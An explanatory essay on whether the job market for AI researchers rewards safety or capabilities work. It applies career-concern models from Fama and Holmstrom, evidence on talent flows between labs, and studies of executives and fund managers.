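# Does the job market reward AI researchers for safety or for capabilities? Reputation and career concerns beyond the current employer

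## What is a career concern, and who hires AI researchers?

People have career concerns when they choose what to do now partly for its expected effect on their later jobs and pay. Economists developed the idea to explain why managers might work hard even when no bonus depends on it. It applies wherever people change employers and later employers can learn something about their earlier work, as in AI research. Suppose a researcher at a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models, has one free week before a release. She can spend it raising the model's score on a coding benchmark or building a test of whether the model helps users who hide a harmful purpose. Her manager would be content with either, so her choice may depend on which one she expects her next employer to notice.

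If her contract paid a bonus for the benchmark score, she would have an explicit incentive, meaning a reward set out in the contract. Even without a promised reward, the week's work may lead to better offers if it makes other people think better of her. Economists call this an implicit incentive. It depends on her record, which is what outsiders know or believe about her past work and conduct, so even excellent work adds nothing to the record if no outsider hears of it. The incentive also depends on the audience for that record, meaning any group whose opinion affects her prospects, such as AI companies, investors, governments or safety nonprofits.

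The week on the benchmark would be capabilities work, which is research and engineering meant to make AI systems do more, or do it more cheaply. The week on the test would be safety work, which is meant to keep AI systems from causing harm. Safety work includes alignment (getting a system to pursue what its developers intend), evaluation and safeguards. Both definitions depend on a project's purpose, so one project can fit both.

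### Fama's claim

The idea that a job market can discipline people without special contracts goes back to the Chicago economist Eugene Fama. He studied large corporations, where managers make the decisions and shareholders bear the risk. Most shareholders spread their money over many firms and have little reason to watch any one closely, so a manager on a fixed wage could slack off or spend the firm's money on comforts at their expense. In *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm*, Fama (1980) argued that such a manager would get worse job offers later, because other employers use past performance to judge talent.

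His formal example runs as follows. What a manager produces in a year, *z*, is the sum of an expected amount, which reflects talent and effort, and noise, the part that comes from luck or from other people. The employer pays the expected amount in advance and absorbs the noise, so slacking this year costs the manager nothing this year. But the market forms next year's expectation, and with it next year's wage *w*, from all the past results it has seen, with the most recent counting most:

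wₜ = (1 − φ)zₜ₋₁ + φ(1 − φ)zₜ₋₂ + φ²(1 − φ)zₜ₋₃ + …

The number φ lies between 0 and 1, and is closer to 1 the noisier the results are. Because the weights add up to exactly 1, the wage cuts that follow a bad year eventually add up to the full shortfall. Fama called this "full ex post settling up". Suppose φ is 0.5 and a manager produces $10,000 less than expected in one year, then goes back to normal. The next wage is $5,000 lower than it would have been, the one after that $2,500 lower, then $1,250, and over time the cuts add up to $10,000. With noisier results and a φ of 0.9, the first cut is only $1,000, and the cuts total about $4,100 after five years, so a manager who retires then never pays back the other $5,900.

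Fama noted that the higher or lower wages may come from other employers, so the firm that gains by paying less may not be the one that lost out. This is why a career concern can influence people beyond what their current employer pays for or orders. He also thought the effect could overshoot, as with young economists, for whom the quality of one article can matter more to their reputation and later earnings than it does to the publisher. AI researchers who publish are in a similar position.

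Fama's argument needed three conditions. The manager's talents and tastes must be uncertain, so that the market can learn from results. The market must use that information sensibly. And the wage revisions must be large enough to outweigh the temptation to slack, though Fama admitted that this condition, in its general form, amounts to assuming the desired result. Bengt Holmstrom built an explicit model of the argument in a 1982 essay, *Managerial Incentive Problems*, which a journal republished as Holmstrom (1999). He found that Fama's conclusion holds only under narrow assumptions and that career motives can do harm as well as good.

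A different limit matters more for AI safety. In Fama's account, lower later wages make up for losses to the firm, chiefly to its investors. If a researcher skips a safety test and the harm falls on the public, her later wages drop only if later employers count that harm against her. The market could therefore work exactly as Fama described and she could still have no career reason to run the test. Whether she has one depends largely on who the later employers are.

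### The audiences

Frontier labs are the most prominent employers of AI researchers, and they hire for both safety and capabilities. Zeki Data, a British data company, tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering jobs at ten AI companies, according to Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, but that figure does not separate safety staff from everyone else. By Zeki's count, research and engineering headcount has grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at Google DeepMind, with the first two starting from a much smaller base. Labs also compete for safety researchers in particular, so a safety record is valuable to at least some of them. *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster* (Brandom, 2026) reported that Anthropic was continuing to draw alignment researchers away from OpenAI, and mentioned the departure of Andrea Vallone,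 a senior leader of safety research at OpenAI.

Startups are a second outlet for AI researchers, and investors decide whether a researcher can found one. They will fund a researcher with a strong record long before there is a product. David Silver, who led work on the game-playing system AlphaGo at DeepMind, left to start Ineffable Intelligence, which raised a first round of $1.1 billion. Thinking Machines Lab, the startup of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, lost several of its founding team to OpenAI in January 2026. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, observed that venture capitalists generally dislike seeing founders leave. Murati reportedly told her staff that she had dismissed one of the departing cofounders for "unethical conduct", but OpenAI told its staff that it did not share the concern.

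Most of the remaining audiences are not competing to build the most capable model. Independent evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, test what models can do and how they behave. Government institutes, the best known of which is the UK's AI Security Institute, do similar work. Safety is the main business of both, so they have reason to value a safety record, but they also need people who understand how frontier models work, and much of that knowledge comes from building them. Universities hire across the whole field and judge candidates largely by publications. Philanthropic funders, such as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), employ few researchers directly, but a good deal of safety research outside companies depends on their grants, so their opinion matters to anyone who hopes to do that research.

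A researcher has no reason to weigh these audiences equally. A university's admiration for her safety test does little for her career if she expects to spend the next decade in frontier labs, but it might help a lot if she wants to run an evaluation team in government. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), top researchers want more than pay. They also want plenty of computing power, a say in what their company builds and room to pursue their own technical ideas. A lab can offer all of these as a reward for past work, while a small nonprofit will struggle to match the computing power.

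### How AI workers move

Career concerns matter only if people change jobs, or could. The broadest evidence on job moves is *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026), which covers 2010 to 2022. Li, Zheng and colleagues started with about 535 million employment records from 58 countries, collected by the data firm Revelio Labs. They identified AI positions by searching job titles and descriptions for 213 AI-related terms, and counted a move whenever someone left an AI position for a job at a different parent company. They used these counts to map yearly flows between publicly listed firms in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia.

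AI hiring became more concentrated, with the top tenth of recruiting firms taking 55.8% of all AI moves in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. Hiring outside AI remained more concentrated, with the top tenth taking about 83% throughout. The researchers' estimates also imply that, in the United States, a firm with twice as many past AI hires as another attracts about 2.06 times as many new ones, slightly more than the 1.95 times for other workers. The gap is larger in Southeast Asia, where the figure for AI workers is about 2.4 times.

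Yet the firms at the center keep changing. Li and colleagues defined each region's core as the top tenth of firms on a score that is high when a firm recruits from other well-connected firms. In the United States, 72.6% of firms in the AI core stayed there from one year to the next, compared with 90.5% of firms in the core for other workers. In Europe the figures were 66.9% and 91.0%. A fairly small group of employers does most of the hiring, so their preferences matter a lot to a researcher's career, but the group may be different in five years.

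Investors also seem to take an interest in these flows. When a firm's position in the network improved by one standard deviation, its enterprise value (roughly, the market value of its shares and debt, less its cash) was about 2.3% higher the next year, after adjustment for workforce size and assets. Li and colleagues are cautious about the cause, since good prospects may attract both workers and investors.

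It is uncertain how much of this applies to frontier labs. The data exclude OpenAI and Anthropic because they were private companies, and end in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. Many of the workers are far from frontier research; JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors were among the ten most central American firms in 2022. The 213 search terms fall into six categories, including robotics and hardware but not safety. The study can show that AI workers move and where they go, but not what kind of record led to those moves.

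Nolan reported from Zeki's data that about three in five of the researchers and engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to three direct rivals, with 25% going to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, DeepMind's share of research and advanced-engineering hires fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26, which suggests that leading positions have remained insecure since 2022.

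Zeki also compares hires with departures:

| Lab | Hires per departure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 | 2025 |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 2025 |
| Meta | 3 | 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 | third quarter of 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | about 12 | second quarter of 2023 |

These ratios reflect how fast a lab is growing as well as how loyal its staff are. If two labs of 100 people each lose 10 in a year, their staff are equally likely to leave. But if one lab doubles in size that year, it has hired 110 people and its ratio is 11 to 1, while if the other grows by a tenth, it has hired 20 and its ratio is 2 to 1.

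Retention rates are a better guide, though the available ones are older. In May 2025, the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) published figures from a platform that tracks more than 650 million professionals. Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it hired over the previous two years, DeepMind 78% and OpenAI 67% (Fortune, 2025). Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to leave Anthropic for OpenAI, and the ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. SignalFire (2026) put attrition among engineers at about 9%. If that is a yearly rate, roughly 83% would remain after two years. The measures are not identical, but on these numbers Anthropic and DeepMind were losing people at a fairly ordinary pace for the technology industry, and OpenAI somewhat faster.

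Some of the most prominent moves followed famous capabilities work. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who helped build one of Google's first chatbots, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Shazeer had already quit Google once, frustrated that the company was slow to commercialize his chatbot, and Google had later brought him back (Kahn, 2026, *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind*). His impatience evidently did not put off later employers, but it might not have mattered with a record like his, so his case is weak evidence about less famous people.

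The movement figures show that Anthropic recruits successfully, but not that the market rewards safety, which the company presents as its mission. They cover research and engineering staff of all kinds, and the DeepMind employees whom Nolan interviewed gave reasons such as low morale and the appeal of stock in companies about to go public. A source told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has expressed concern about recruits who come for the money rather than the mission.

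### Two separate questions

A researcher at a frontier lab therefore has good reason to care what other labs think of her. Whether this leads her to work on the benchmark or the safety test depends on which record raises her market value, and with which audience. How strongly it influences her is a separate question. Employers might pay well for a safety record but have little effect on anyone's conduct if they cannot tell a careful tester from a careless one. Even a small difference in reward might decide how a researcher spends a free week if her manager is happy either way, because she has few other reasons to choose one over the other. There is little direct evidence about AI researchers on either question, and much of the best measurement comes from finance, science and other occupations.

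## How can the prospect of a later job discipline a researcher now?

Fama argued that later wages can keep a manager working hard today, but he did not work out how hard. Holmstrom did so with a model in which a person chooses each year how much effort to make while employers are still learning how able she is. He had corporate managers in mind, but the mathematics does not depend on the job, so this section applies the model to an AI researcher.

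### The model

Her output in year *t* is the sum of her ability, her effort and noise:

yₜ = η + aₜ + εₜ

Here η is ability, aₜ is effort and εₜ is noise. The researcher dislikes effort, and g(a) measures how much. Each further unit of effort adds more to g(a) than the last. Employers see her output but not her effort. At first neither she nor the employers know her ability, and they share the same estimate of it and are equally unsure.

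No contract ties the researcher's pay to her output. Employers pay at the start of the year, and competition among them pushes her wage up to the output they expect, which is their estimate of her ability plus the effort they think she will make. If she worked for only one year, she would have no reason to make an effort, because she would already have been paid. The same would be true in a long career if everyone knew her ability exactly, because her results could not change their estimate of it.

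Employers revise their estimate of her ability after each year. They cannot observe her effort, but they know how hard it is for her and how she would benefit from it, so they can work out how much effort she will choose to make. They subtract this amount from her output, which leaves ability plus noise. Their new estimate is a weighted average of that figure and the old estimate. The figure gets more weight when it contains little noise and when employers were unsure of her ability beforehand.

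Suppose the initial estimate and the noise each have a variance of 1. The first result is then as informative as the initial estimate, so it gets a weight of 1/2. Employers now have two equally good pieces of information, so the second result gets 1/3. The third gets 1/4, the fourth 1/5 and the fifth 1/6. A very good or very bad first year therefore moves employers' opinion three times as much as an equally good or bad fifth year.

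### Why she works although she fools nobody

Suppose employers estimate a researcher's ability at 10 and expect her effort to add 2, so they pay her 12. If she slacked off and added only 1, her output would average 11. Employers, unaware that she had slacked off, would subtract the usual 2 and take the result as a sign that her ability is 9. If they gave that result a weight of 1/2, their estimate would fall to 9.5 and her next wage by half a unit. The bad result would stay in the average, lowering her wage by a third of a unit the year after and a quarter of a unit the year after that.

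Extra effort would raise her later wages in the same way, so she works harder until the burden of doing any more would outweigh the extra pay. But employers can predict how much effort she will make and allow for it when they judge her results, so their estimate of her ability is correct on average. She gains no advantage from her hard work, yet she cannot stop, because they would mistake her idleness for a lack of talent. Holmstrom compared her position to a rat race.

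A researcher's effort is efficient when the burden of a little more equals the value of the output it adds. If her discount factor is 0.9 and her career has no fixed end, an extra unit of output in the first year raises her later wages by about 1.56 units in present value, so she works harder than is efficient. By the fifth year an extra unit adds only 0.80, and by the tenth 0.53, so she works too little. As employers become certain of her ability, her effort falls toward zero. Holmstrom thought this pattern fitted everyday experience. He cited a study in which younger workers seemed more productive than older ones in the same kinds of job, though he did not find its evidence overwhelming.

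### When a reputation never settles

The incentive fades because ability in this version never changes, so employers eventually learn it. Holmstrom next added a small random change to ability each year. This seems to describe AI research better, since someone who excelled at the methods of five years ago may be mediocre at today's. Each change makes old results a little less informative. In the long run, the new uncertainty exactly offsets what employers learn, and the market puts a constant weight μ on its old estimate and 1 − μ on the latest result each year. This reproduces Fama's wage formula, with μ in place of his φ.

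μ depends on the ratio of the drift's variance to the noise's variance. If the ratio is one-half, μ is 0.5. If it is about one-ninetieth, μ is 0.9, and employers change their minds slowly because most of what they see in any year is luck.

As in Fama's formula, one extra unit of output this year raises her wage by 1 − μ next year and by steadily smaller amounts after that. The discount factor β reduces each of these gains according to how long she waits for it. Adding them up gives the condition for the effort a* that she chooses in this steady state:

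g′(a*) = β(1 − μ) / (1 − βμ)

The left side is the disutility to her of one more unit of effort. Her effort would be efficient if this equaled 1, because one more unit of effort adds one unit of output.

If β is 1, the right side is also 1, whatever the value of μ. The yearly gains add up to one unit, and she does not mind waiting for them, so she works as hard as if she owned everything she produced. This is the case in which Fama was right. It requires only a tiny amount of drift, but with none her effort would eventually disappear.

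When β is below 1, the later gains count for less, so she gets back less than a full unit and makes too little effort. With a β of 0.9, the right side is 0.82 if μ is 0.5, but only 0.47 if μ is 0.9. Noise reduces effort by delaying the reward, which disadvantages any work whose results are hard to read. Career concerns therefore come closest to producing efficient effort when people are patient, results are clear and ability changes often enough that a past success doesn't settle how able someone is now.

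The calculation also assumes that the researcher does not mind risk. But an unlucky year lowers her wage for several years, and the market offers her no insurance against it. This is why Holmstrom expected explicit contracts to remain important even where career concerns are strong.

### When reputation pays too much

Efficient effort at a β of 1 also requires pay to rise linearly with estimated ability. Often pay rises more steeply as estimated ability increases, which economists call a convex return. This can happen, for example, when employers give the biggest jobs to the people they consider most able. A better reputation then raises a researcher's pay in two ways, because employers expect her to do any given job better and also trust her with a job where ability matters more.

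Suppose one more unit of output is worth $10,000 to a lab, and μ is 0.5. If each unit of estimated ability adds $10,000 to a researcher's yearly pay, the extra unit of output earns her $5,000 next year and $10,000 in total, which equals its value to the lab. But suppose she is in line to lead a large training run, where each unit of ability is worth $50,000 a year. The extra unit of output then earns her $25,000 next year alone, so she will produce it even if she would want far more than $10,000 to make up for the effort. Her rivals do the same, and employers allow for the extra effort when they estimate ability, so none of the researchers gets ahead.

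Holmstrom likened this to students who work hard for grades on material of no practical use. The excess effort goes into whatever prospective employers look at. If other labs look at benchmark scores, researchers will put too much effort into raising them. If those labs looked at safety results instead, and pay rose steeply with those results, researchers could put too much effort into safety, or at least into visible safety work. If pay flattens out at the top, people make too little effort.

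Career incentives can also be too strong inside a single firm. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström argued that they can lead to wasteful pandering and that they favor the parts of a job that superiors can easily see. He gave the BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico as an example of lopsided incentives. BP had encouraged its exploration arm to be more aggressive, and successful exploration is easy to measure. A slight delay in repairing a backup system is hard to notice and seems to carry little risk, so people under pressure let it happen. Holmström added that a firm can weaken career incentives by basing raises and promotions on seniority. This would only partly work for an AI lab, because rivals could still bid for its most visible people.

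### When a project is a test of talent

A researcher chooses which projects to propose as well as how hard to work, and each project she takes on gives outsiders new evidence about her. Holmstrom showed that this can put her interests in conflict with her employer's even if she is willing to work hard.

In his example a person is either talented or not, and a project either succeeds or fails. Her later pay is proportional to the probability that employers assign to her being talented. Suppose they start at 50% and she can propose one of two projects, which would earn the firm the same amount if they succeeded and lose it the same amount if they failed:

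| | Mostly skill | Mostly luck |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if she is talented | 90% | 65% |
| Chance of success if she is not | 30% | 55% |
| Overall chance of success | 60% | 60% |
| Probability that she is talented, after a success | 75% | 54% |
| Probability that she is talented, after a failure | 12.5% | 44% |

The firm has no reason to prefer either project. For the researcher, the project that depends mostly on skill is a large gamble, because its result would reveal a lot about her ability. Her average reputation afterwards would still be 50%, but if she dislikes risk, she would rather propose the project that depends on luck, and would most prefer to propose nothing, which keeps her reputation at 50% for certain. She can say that she found no project worth pursuing, and her superiors cannot contradict her, because only she knows what the options were.

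A fixed salary would not solve the problem, because a researcher's later pay would still depend on her results. If a success raises her reputation, other firms will offer her more and her employer will have to match them, while a failure reduces what she can earn later. Holmstrom suggested stock options as a possible remedy, because they offer a share of the gains without a share of the losses, but he did not work out the idea.

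The outcome is worse if the researcher has private information that she cannot prove. In a second example, a project either earns or loses the firm one unit. An untalented person has a 50% chance of success, while a talented one has a chance *s* that varies from project to project. Only the researcher sees *s*, but she still does not know whether she is talented. The firm would gain on average from every project with *s* above 50%.

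If she proposed all of those projects, their average *s* would be 75%, and employers would judge her successes and failures on that basis. She would then expect to lose from a project with an *s* of 60%, because it fails more often than employers assume and they count each failure against her. She gains only from projects with an *s* above 75%. But once employers realize she proposes only those, they assume an average of 87.5%, and she needs a project better than that. The standard keeps rising until she proposes nothing, even if she does not mind risk. Holmstrom compared the result to the used-car market, where buyers pay only for average quality, so owners of good cars withdraw.

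He did not think real firms were so paralyzed. If pay rises steeply with reputation, a gamble becomes more attractive. A researcher who thinks the market underrates her may also want a hard test, and employers may then see her willingness to take one as a sign of talent.

Pay that depends on results does not fully repair the damage either. *Career Concerns and Contingent Compensation* (Caruana and Celentani, 2002) considers managers who either can foresee whether a project will succeed or have no idea. Firms compete for them with short contracts and may pay differently for success, for failure and for not investing. Even so, early in their careers, only managers with a good reputation make the right choices. Those with a middling reputation invest too little, and those with a poor one invest too much. To get sensible decisions, a firm sometimes has to pay generously after a bad result. A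 binding long-term contract could remove the problem, but Caruana and Celentani rule it out because one side or the other would want to break it once the first results were in.

### A researcher who could test her own model

Holmstrom's argument about projects can be applied to a researcher deciding whether to propose a test that might expose flaws in her own model, though he did not write about AI or safety testing. Suppose she led the work on a model's safeguards and has thought of a way to check whether a persistent user could get around them. Whether the safeguards hold depends largely on how well she did her job. If the figures for the project that depends mostly on skill apply here, the test will move her reputation from 50% to either 75% or 12.5%. If she keeps the idea to herself, her reputation stays at 50%.

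A researcher who dislikes risk will therefore not propose a test, even if it is free and the lab would want it. If she has to propose one, she may prefer a test so hard that every lab's model fails it, because a failure would then reveal little about her in particular. The test would look rigorous but be less useful for deciding whether this model is ready for release.

When an investment by one of Holmstrom's managers fails, the firm loses money. But a failed test is often the most valuable result the lab could get, because the lab can then fix the flaw before release. The researcher may therefore be hurt most by the very result that would best serve the lab and its users.

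In practice, silence might not protect the researcher as it does in the example. If users discover the flaw after release and employers trace it to her, she may end up worse off than if she had run the test. Silence also protects her only if nobody else knows the test was possible. If every lab ran the same test before every release, her reputation would no longer depend on whether she proposed it, and a lab that skipped it would have to explain why.

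The incentive also changes if someone else does the testing. A person whose job is to find flaws succeeds by finding one, so her career concerns give her a reason to choose the most revealing test. This is a reason to have a model tested by people who didn't build it, whether in another team or at an outside evaluator. A lab could also follow the logic of Caruana and Celentani and pay researchers well for reporting flaws in their own work. But the bonus would have to be large, because the lab pays it once, while a damaged reputation may continue to hurt a researcher's prospects with other employers.

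### Evidence from executives and fund managers

No study discussed here tests the model on AI researchers. The evidence comes from chief executives and investment managers, whose results are public.

Executives close to retirement have fewer years than young ones in which to benefit from a better reputation. If boards want both to have strong incentives overall, they should tie the older executives' pay more closely to results. Gibbons and Murphy (1991) tested this prediction in *Optimal Incentive Contracts in the Presence of Career Concerns* and found support for it in the relation between chief executives' pay and their companies' stock-market performance. Rosen, surveying research on executive pay, also concluded that the evidence favored a growing emphasis on current performance over a career.

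This evidence is indirect, since it concerns how boards write contracts, not how executives behave. It is also mixed. A study of managers at one industrial company found the reverse, with bonuses depending more on performance for people with less seniority. The theory could have predicted that too, under some assumptions about how ability and effort combine, so the contracts are a rather weak test of it.

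Barro and Barro's *Pay, Performance, and Turnover of Bank CEOs* found that, at large commercial banks between 1982 and 1987, pay responded less to performance as chief executives gained experience. This would be expected if each new result changes the market's opinion of an executive less than the one before. The finding does not necessarily conflict with Gibbons and Murphy, because total pay reflects both the market's opinion, which should respond less to results as experience grows, and the contract, which should respond more as retirement approaches. Executives also do not clearly neglect the future when they are about to leave. Murphy and Gibbons's *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?* (1992) found that company research spending tended to be highest in a chief executive's final years, although they had expected it to be cut then.

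Fund managers provide a more direct test. In *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, Chevalier and Ellison followed 453 people who were each the sole manager of an American stock fund at the start of 1992, 1993 or 1994, for a total of 1,320 yearly observations. They counted managers as "terminated" if they lost the position and then either disappeared from the industry's main database or managed less money. This happened in 15.5% of cases. They measured performance as a fund's return beyond what its exposure to the market would explain.

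For a manager of average age, about 44, doing ten percentage points worse than average raised the probability of termination by about 7 points. For a manager ten years younger, the increase was 14 points. The model predicts this difference if employers know less about younger people and so learn more from each result.

Younger managers also had good reason to be cautious. Among those under 45, the risk of termination rose steeply as returns fell below the market's, but beating the market by a lot was hardly safer than beating it by a little. When a fund trailed the market, an unusual mix of industries added to the risk. If the mix was one standard deviation further than average from the typical fund's, a 35-year-old manager's risk of termination was 4.5 percentage points higher than performance alone would explain, and a 45-year-old's was 2.7 points higher. For a 35-year-old with the same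 mix who beat the market, the estimated increase was 2 points, but that figure is too uncertain to rely on.

The managers' behavior fitted these incentives. A manager ten years younger than average chose a mix of industries about 11% closer to the typical fund's. One ten years older than average took about 7% more risk from individual stock choices. Chevalier and Ellison noted that research on economic forecasters and stock analysts had found similar patterns, with younger people staying closer to the consensus.

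It is less certain that learning about ability explains the pattern. Older managers may be more entrenched, and some managers counted as terminated may have left by choice. Fund companies may also dismiss managers to please investors. On one estimate, replacing a manager after a poor year cut the resulting outflow of investors' money by nearly half. But as Chevalier and Ellison pointed out, a manager who fears for his job has the same incentive whatever the employer's reason for firing him. The same would hold for an AI researcher at a lab that promotes people whose work impresses its investors, even if the lab's managers think the investors are wrong.

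If AI researchers respond as fund managers did, the youngest will be the most reluctant to propose an unfamiliar safety test and will prefer the tests that other labs run. But the size of the effect could be quite different, because a fund's returns appear in a database every month under one manager's name, while a researcher usually works in a team and may not be allowed to publish.

### When the market rewards what society wants

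In Holmstrom's model, a researcher puts in the efficient amount of effort if the discount factor is 1 and pay is proportional to ability. But that effort is efficient only for producing what employers count as output, and, as in Fama's account, employers may not count harm to the public. The market therefore rewards what society wants only if employers care about that harm, either for its own sake or because customers, courts or regulators make them pay for it.

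Prospective employers must also be able to see who did what. A researcher's current lab may want to hide this, because rivals will bid for anyone who is visibly excellent. Koch and Peyrache (2008), in *Aligning Ambition and Incentives*, showed that an employer can do best by designing contracts that leave outsiders unsure how able its workers are. A lab might have good security reasons to keep its safety work confidential, but doing so would also weaken its researchers' career incentives to do that work well.

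The hardest condition to meet may be that the job market rewards researchers for finding serious flaws in their own models. A researcher who finds such a flaw shows that she is good at testing, but perhaps also that she is not good at building. She has a career reason to look for flaws only if later employers credit her for finding one more than they fault her for building a model that had it.

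## What can outside employers see of safety and capabilities work?

An employer who wants to hire an AI researcher has usually never watched her work, and has to judge her by whatever gets out of her current lab. Each of the usual signals reveals different things about the two kinds of work:

| Signal | Capabilities work | Safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Describe new methods, though labs hold back many of the most valuable ones | Describe methods and findings, but seldom show whether a product became safer |
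| Credits on a model release | Link her to a product whose abilities anyone can try | Link her to the same product, but a lack of incidents may owe little to her |
| Open code | Lets others measure a gain in speed or accuracy | Lets others reuse a test, but code that protects a live product usually stays private |
| Benchmark results | Allow comparison across labs | Allow some comparison, but a good score may mean that the test was easy |
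| Referrals | Come from colleagues who know about her unpublished methods | Come from what may be the only people who know what she prevented |
| Interviews | Reveal technical skill within hours | Reveal the same skill, but not whether she would report bad news under pressure |
| Public writing | Shows how she thinks, within the limits of confidentiality | Shows her judgment about risks, but little of her conduct inside the lab |

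Papers are the easiest of these to count, but there are now too many for an employer to read. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of papers from ten venues, the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR together accepted 3,669 papers in 2020 and 12,319 in 2025. Employers therefore learn less from one more acceptance than they used to, and referrals probably matter more.

### A model with two kinds of work

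In Holmstrom's one-task model, a noisier result does less to change employers' opinion of a researcher. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, extended the approach to several kinds of effort and several signals. In the simplest version, a researcher works this year and gets her reward next year, and she chooses the effort a* at which

g′(a*) = β × (variance of ability) / (variance of ability + variance of noise)

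The left side is again the burden of one more unit of effort, and β is the discount factor. The fraction is the weight employers put on her result.

Suppose that a researcher has one ability for capabilities work and a separate one for safety work. Employers are equally unsure of both, with a variance of 1. Noise has a variance of 0.5 in capabilities results and 9 in safety results, and β is 0.9. If the market pays the same price for a unit of either ability, an extra unit of effort earns her:

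- 0.9 × 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.60 in capabilities work
- 0.9 × 1/(1 + 9) = 0.09 in safety work

The market would have to pay about 6.7 times as much for safety ability as for capabilities ability to draw equal effort into both. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates, but they show that employers could value both abilities equally and still give a researcher far more reason to work on capabilities.

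The size of the gap depends on some other assumptions:

| Version of the example | Reward for capabilities effort | Reward for safety effort | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.60 | 0.09 | 6.7 |
| Rewards continue over a career with no fixed end | 1.83 | 0.56 | 3.2 |
| Employers also interview her, with a noise variance of 1 for each ability | 0.45 | 0.05 | 9.5 |
| Both results reveal a single general talent | 0.58 | 0.03 | 18 |

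A long career narrows the gap because employers can combine many noisy results. They learn little about a researcher's safety ability in any one year, so they give weight to old results for longer.

Interviews widen the relative gap between the rewards for capabilities and safety effort. Dewatripont and colleagues showed that when employers get an extra signal of talent that effort can't affect, they rely less on results, which weakens the incentive to put in effort. In the example, the interview cuts the reward for capabilities effort by a quarter and the reward for safety effort by almost half.

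The gap is widest when employers are looking for general talent and treat both kinds of work as evidence of it, because they then give most of the weight to the clearer signal. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2004), in *Career Concerns, Monetary Incentives and Job Design*, describe this as a shift in the market's attention, with employers looking more at other signals when one becomes noisier. A lab that hires "strong researchers" for its safety team based on their benchmark results would reward capabilities work even though it wanted safety staff.

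So far, effort on one task has not made the other any harder. But a week has only so many hours. Kaarbøe and Olsen considered people whose tasks compete in this way, such as a doctor who can treat more patients or spend longer with each one. Their formula for the burden of effort, with *a* for one task and *b* for the other, is

C(a, b) = ½a² + ½b² + γab

where γ is between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the tasks compete. If γ is 0, the researcher in the first version of the example puts in 0.60 units of capabilities effort and 0.09 of safety effort. If γ is 0.1, her safety effort drops to 0.03. At 0.15 it reaches zero, because her capabilities effort adds 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.09 to the burden of starting any safety work, which is all that the safety work would earn her. A modest conflict over time can therefore turn a weak incentive into none.

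Her lab could restore the balance with an explicit incentive for safety work. Kaarbøe and Olsen found that such incentives may need to be strongest early in a career, when the outside market most strongly favors the other task. Gibbons and Murphy had reached the opposite conclusion, but for jobs in which a single measure captures everything the employer wants. The incentive would also require a safety result clear enough to write into a contract, and the lack of clear results is what caused the imbalance.

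More information does not always help, either. In an example from Dewatripont and colleagues, everyone can see the condition of a worker's machine, but nobody can see his output. Hard work wears the machine out, so he works less to look skilled. A safety researcher would be in a similar position if outsiders could see how long her team had delayed a release but not what the team had found.

In another of their examples, a student works harder when universities and employers learn only whether she passed. Her talent is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 5, and effort adds 1 to her grade. If they see the exact grade, effort gains her at most 1/3. If they see only whether she passed, which requires a grade of at least 1, effort gains her 2/3, because a pass puts her in the same group as the best students. A pass-or-fail safety audit might motivate researchers in the same way. However, Dewatripont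 and colleagues also showed that exact grades motivate more when talent and luck follow smoother, single-peaked distributions such as the bell curve.

### Credit for harm that did not happen

There is good reason to assume that safety results are noisy. Much safety work succeeds when nothing happens, and usually nothing would have happened anyway. Suppose the chance of a serious incident is 1% a year with a careful engineer and 2% with a careless one, and an employer thinks an engineer is equally likely to be either. After a year without an incident, the employer should raise the probability that she is careful from 50% to only 50.3%. Ten years without one would raise it to 52.5%. An incident in the first year would cut it to 33%, even though careful engineers are sometimes unlucky. Someone who makes a model faster doesn't have this problem, because users notice the difference every time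 they run it.

The engineer's work becomes much easier to judge if testers attack the system many times. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time against a careless engineer's safeguards and 1% against a careful one's. If 10 out of 1,000 attacks succeed, the probability that she is careful rises from 50% to 96%. But an employer can learn from this only if the lab publishes the result and the testers' attacks resemble real ones.

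The best-known study of how organizations reward prevention is *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001). Repenning and Sterman used more than a dozen case studies, in industries including cars, chemicals, oil, semiconductors and telecommunications, to investigate why so many companies adopted proven methods for improving their processes and then got little out of them.

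Repenning and Sterman's explanation starts with a manager whose team is behind its target. The team can work harder, or it can spend time on maintenance, training and finding the causes of defects. The second option does more good in the end, but it takes people away from production now, and the benefit may take months or years to arrive. Skipping maintenance raises output at once, but the machines later deteriorate, so the team falls further behind and has even less time for maintenance. Repenning and Sterman call this the "capability trap", where capability means how well a process works, not AI capabilities.

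Managers may overestimate the benefit of pressuring workers. Suppose a manager demands more output and gets the equivalent of six extra hours of work per person each week, two from shorter breaks and four from skipped maintenance and training. The manager sees only the output, so he overestimates the benefit of pressure by a factor of three. Companies then promote the people who rescue troubled projects, and those people go on to favor others like themselves. At one firm in the study, engineers called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone hid known defects, hoping somebody else's would be discovered first.

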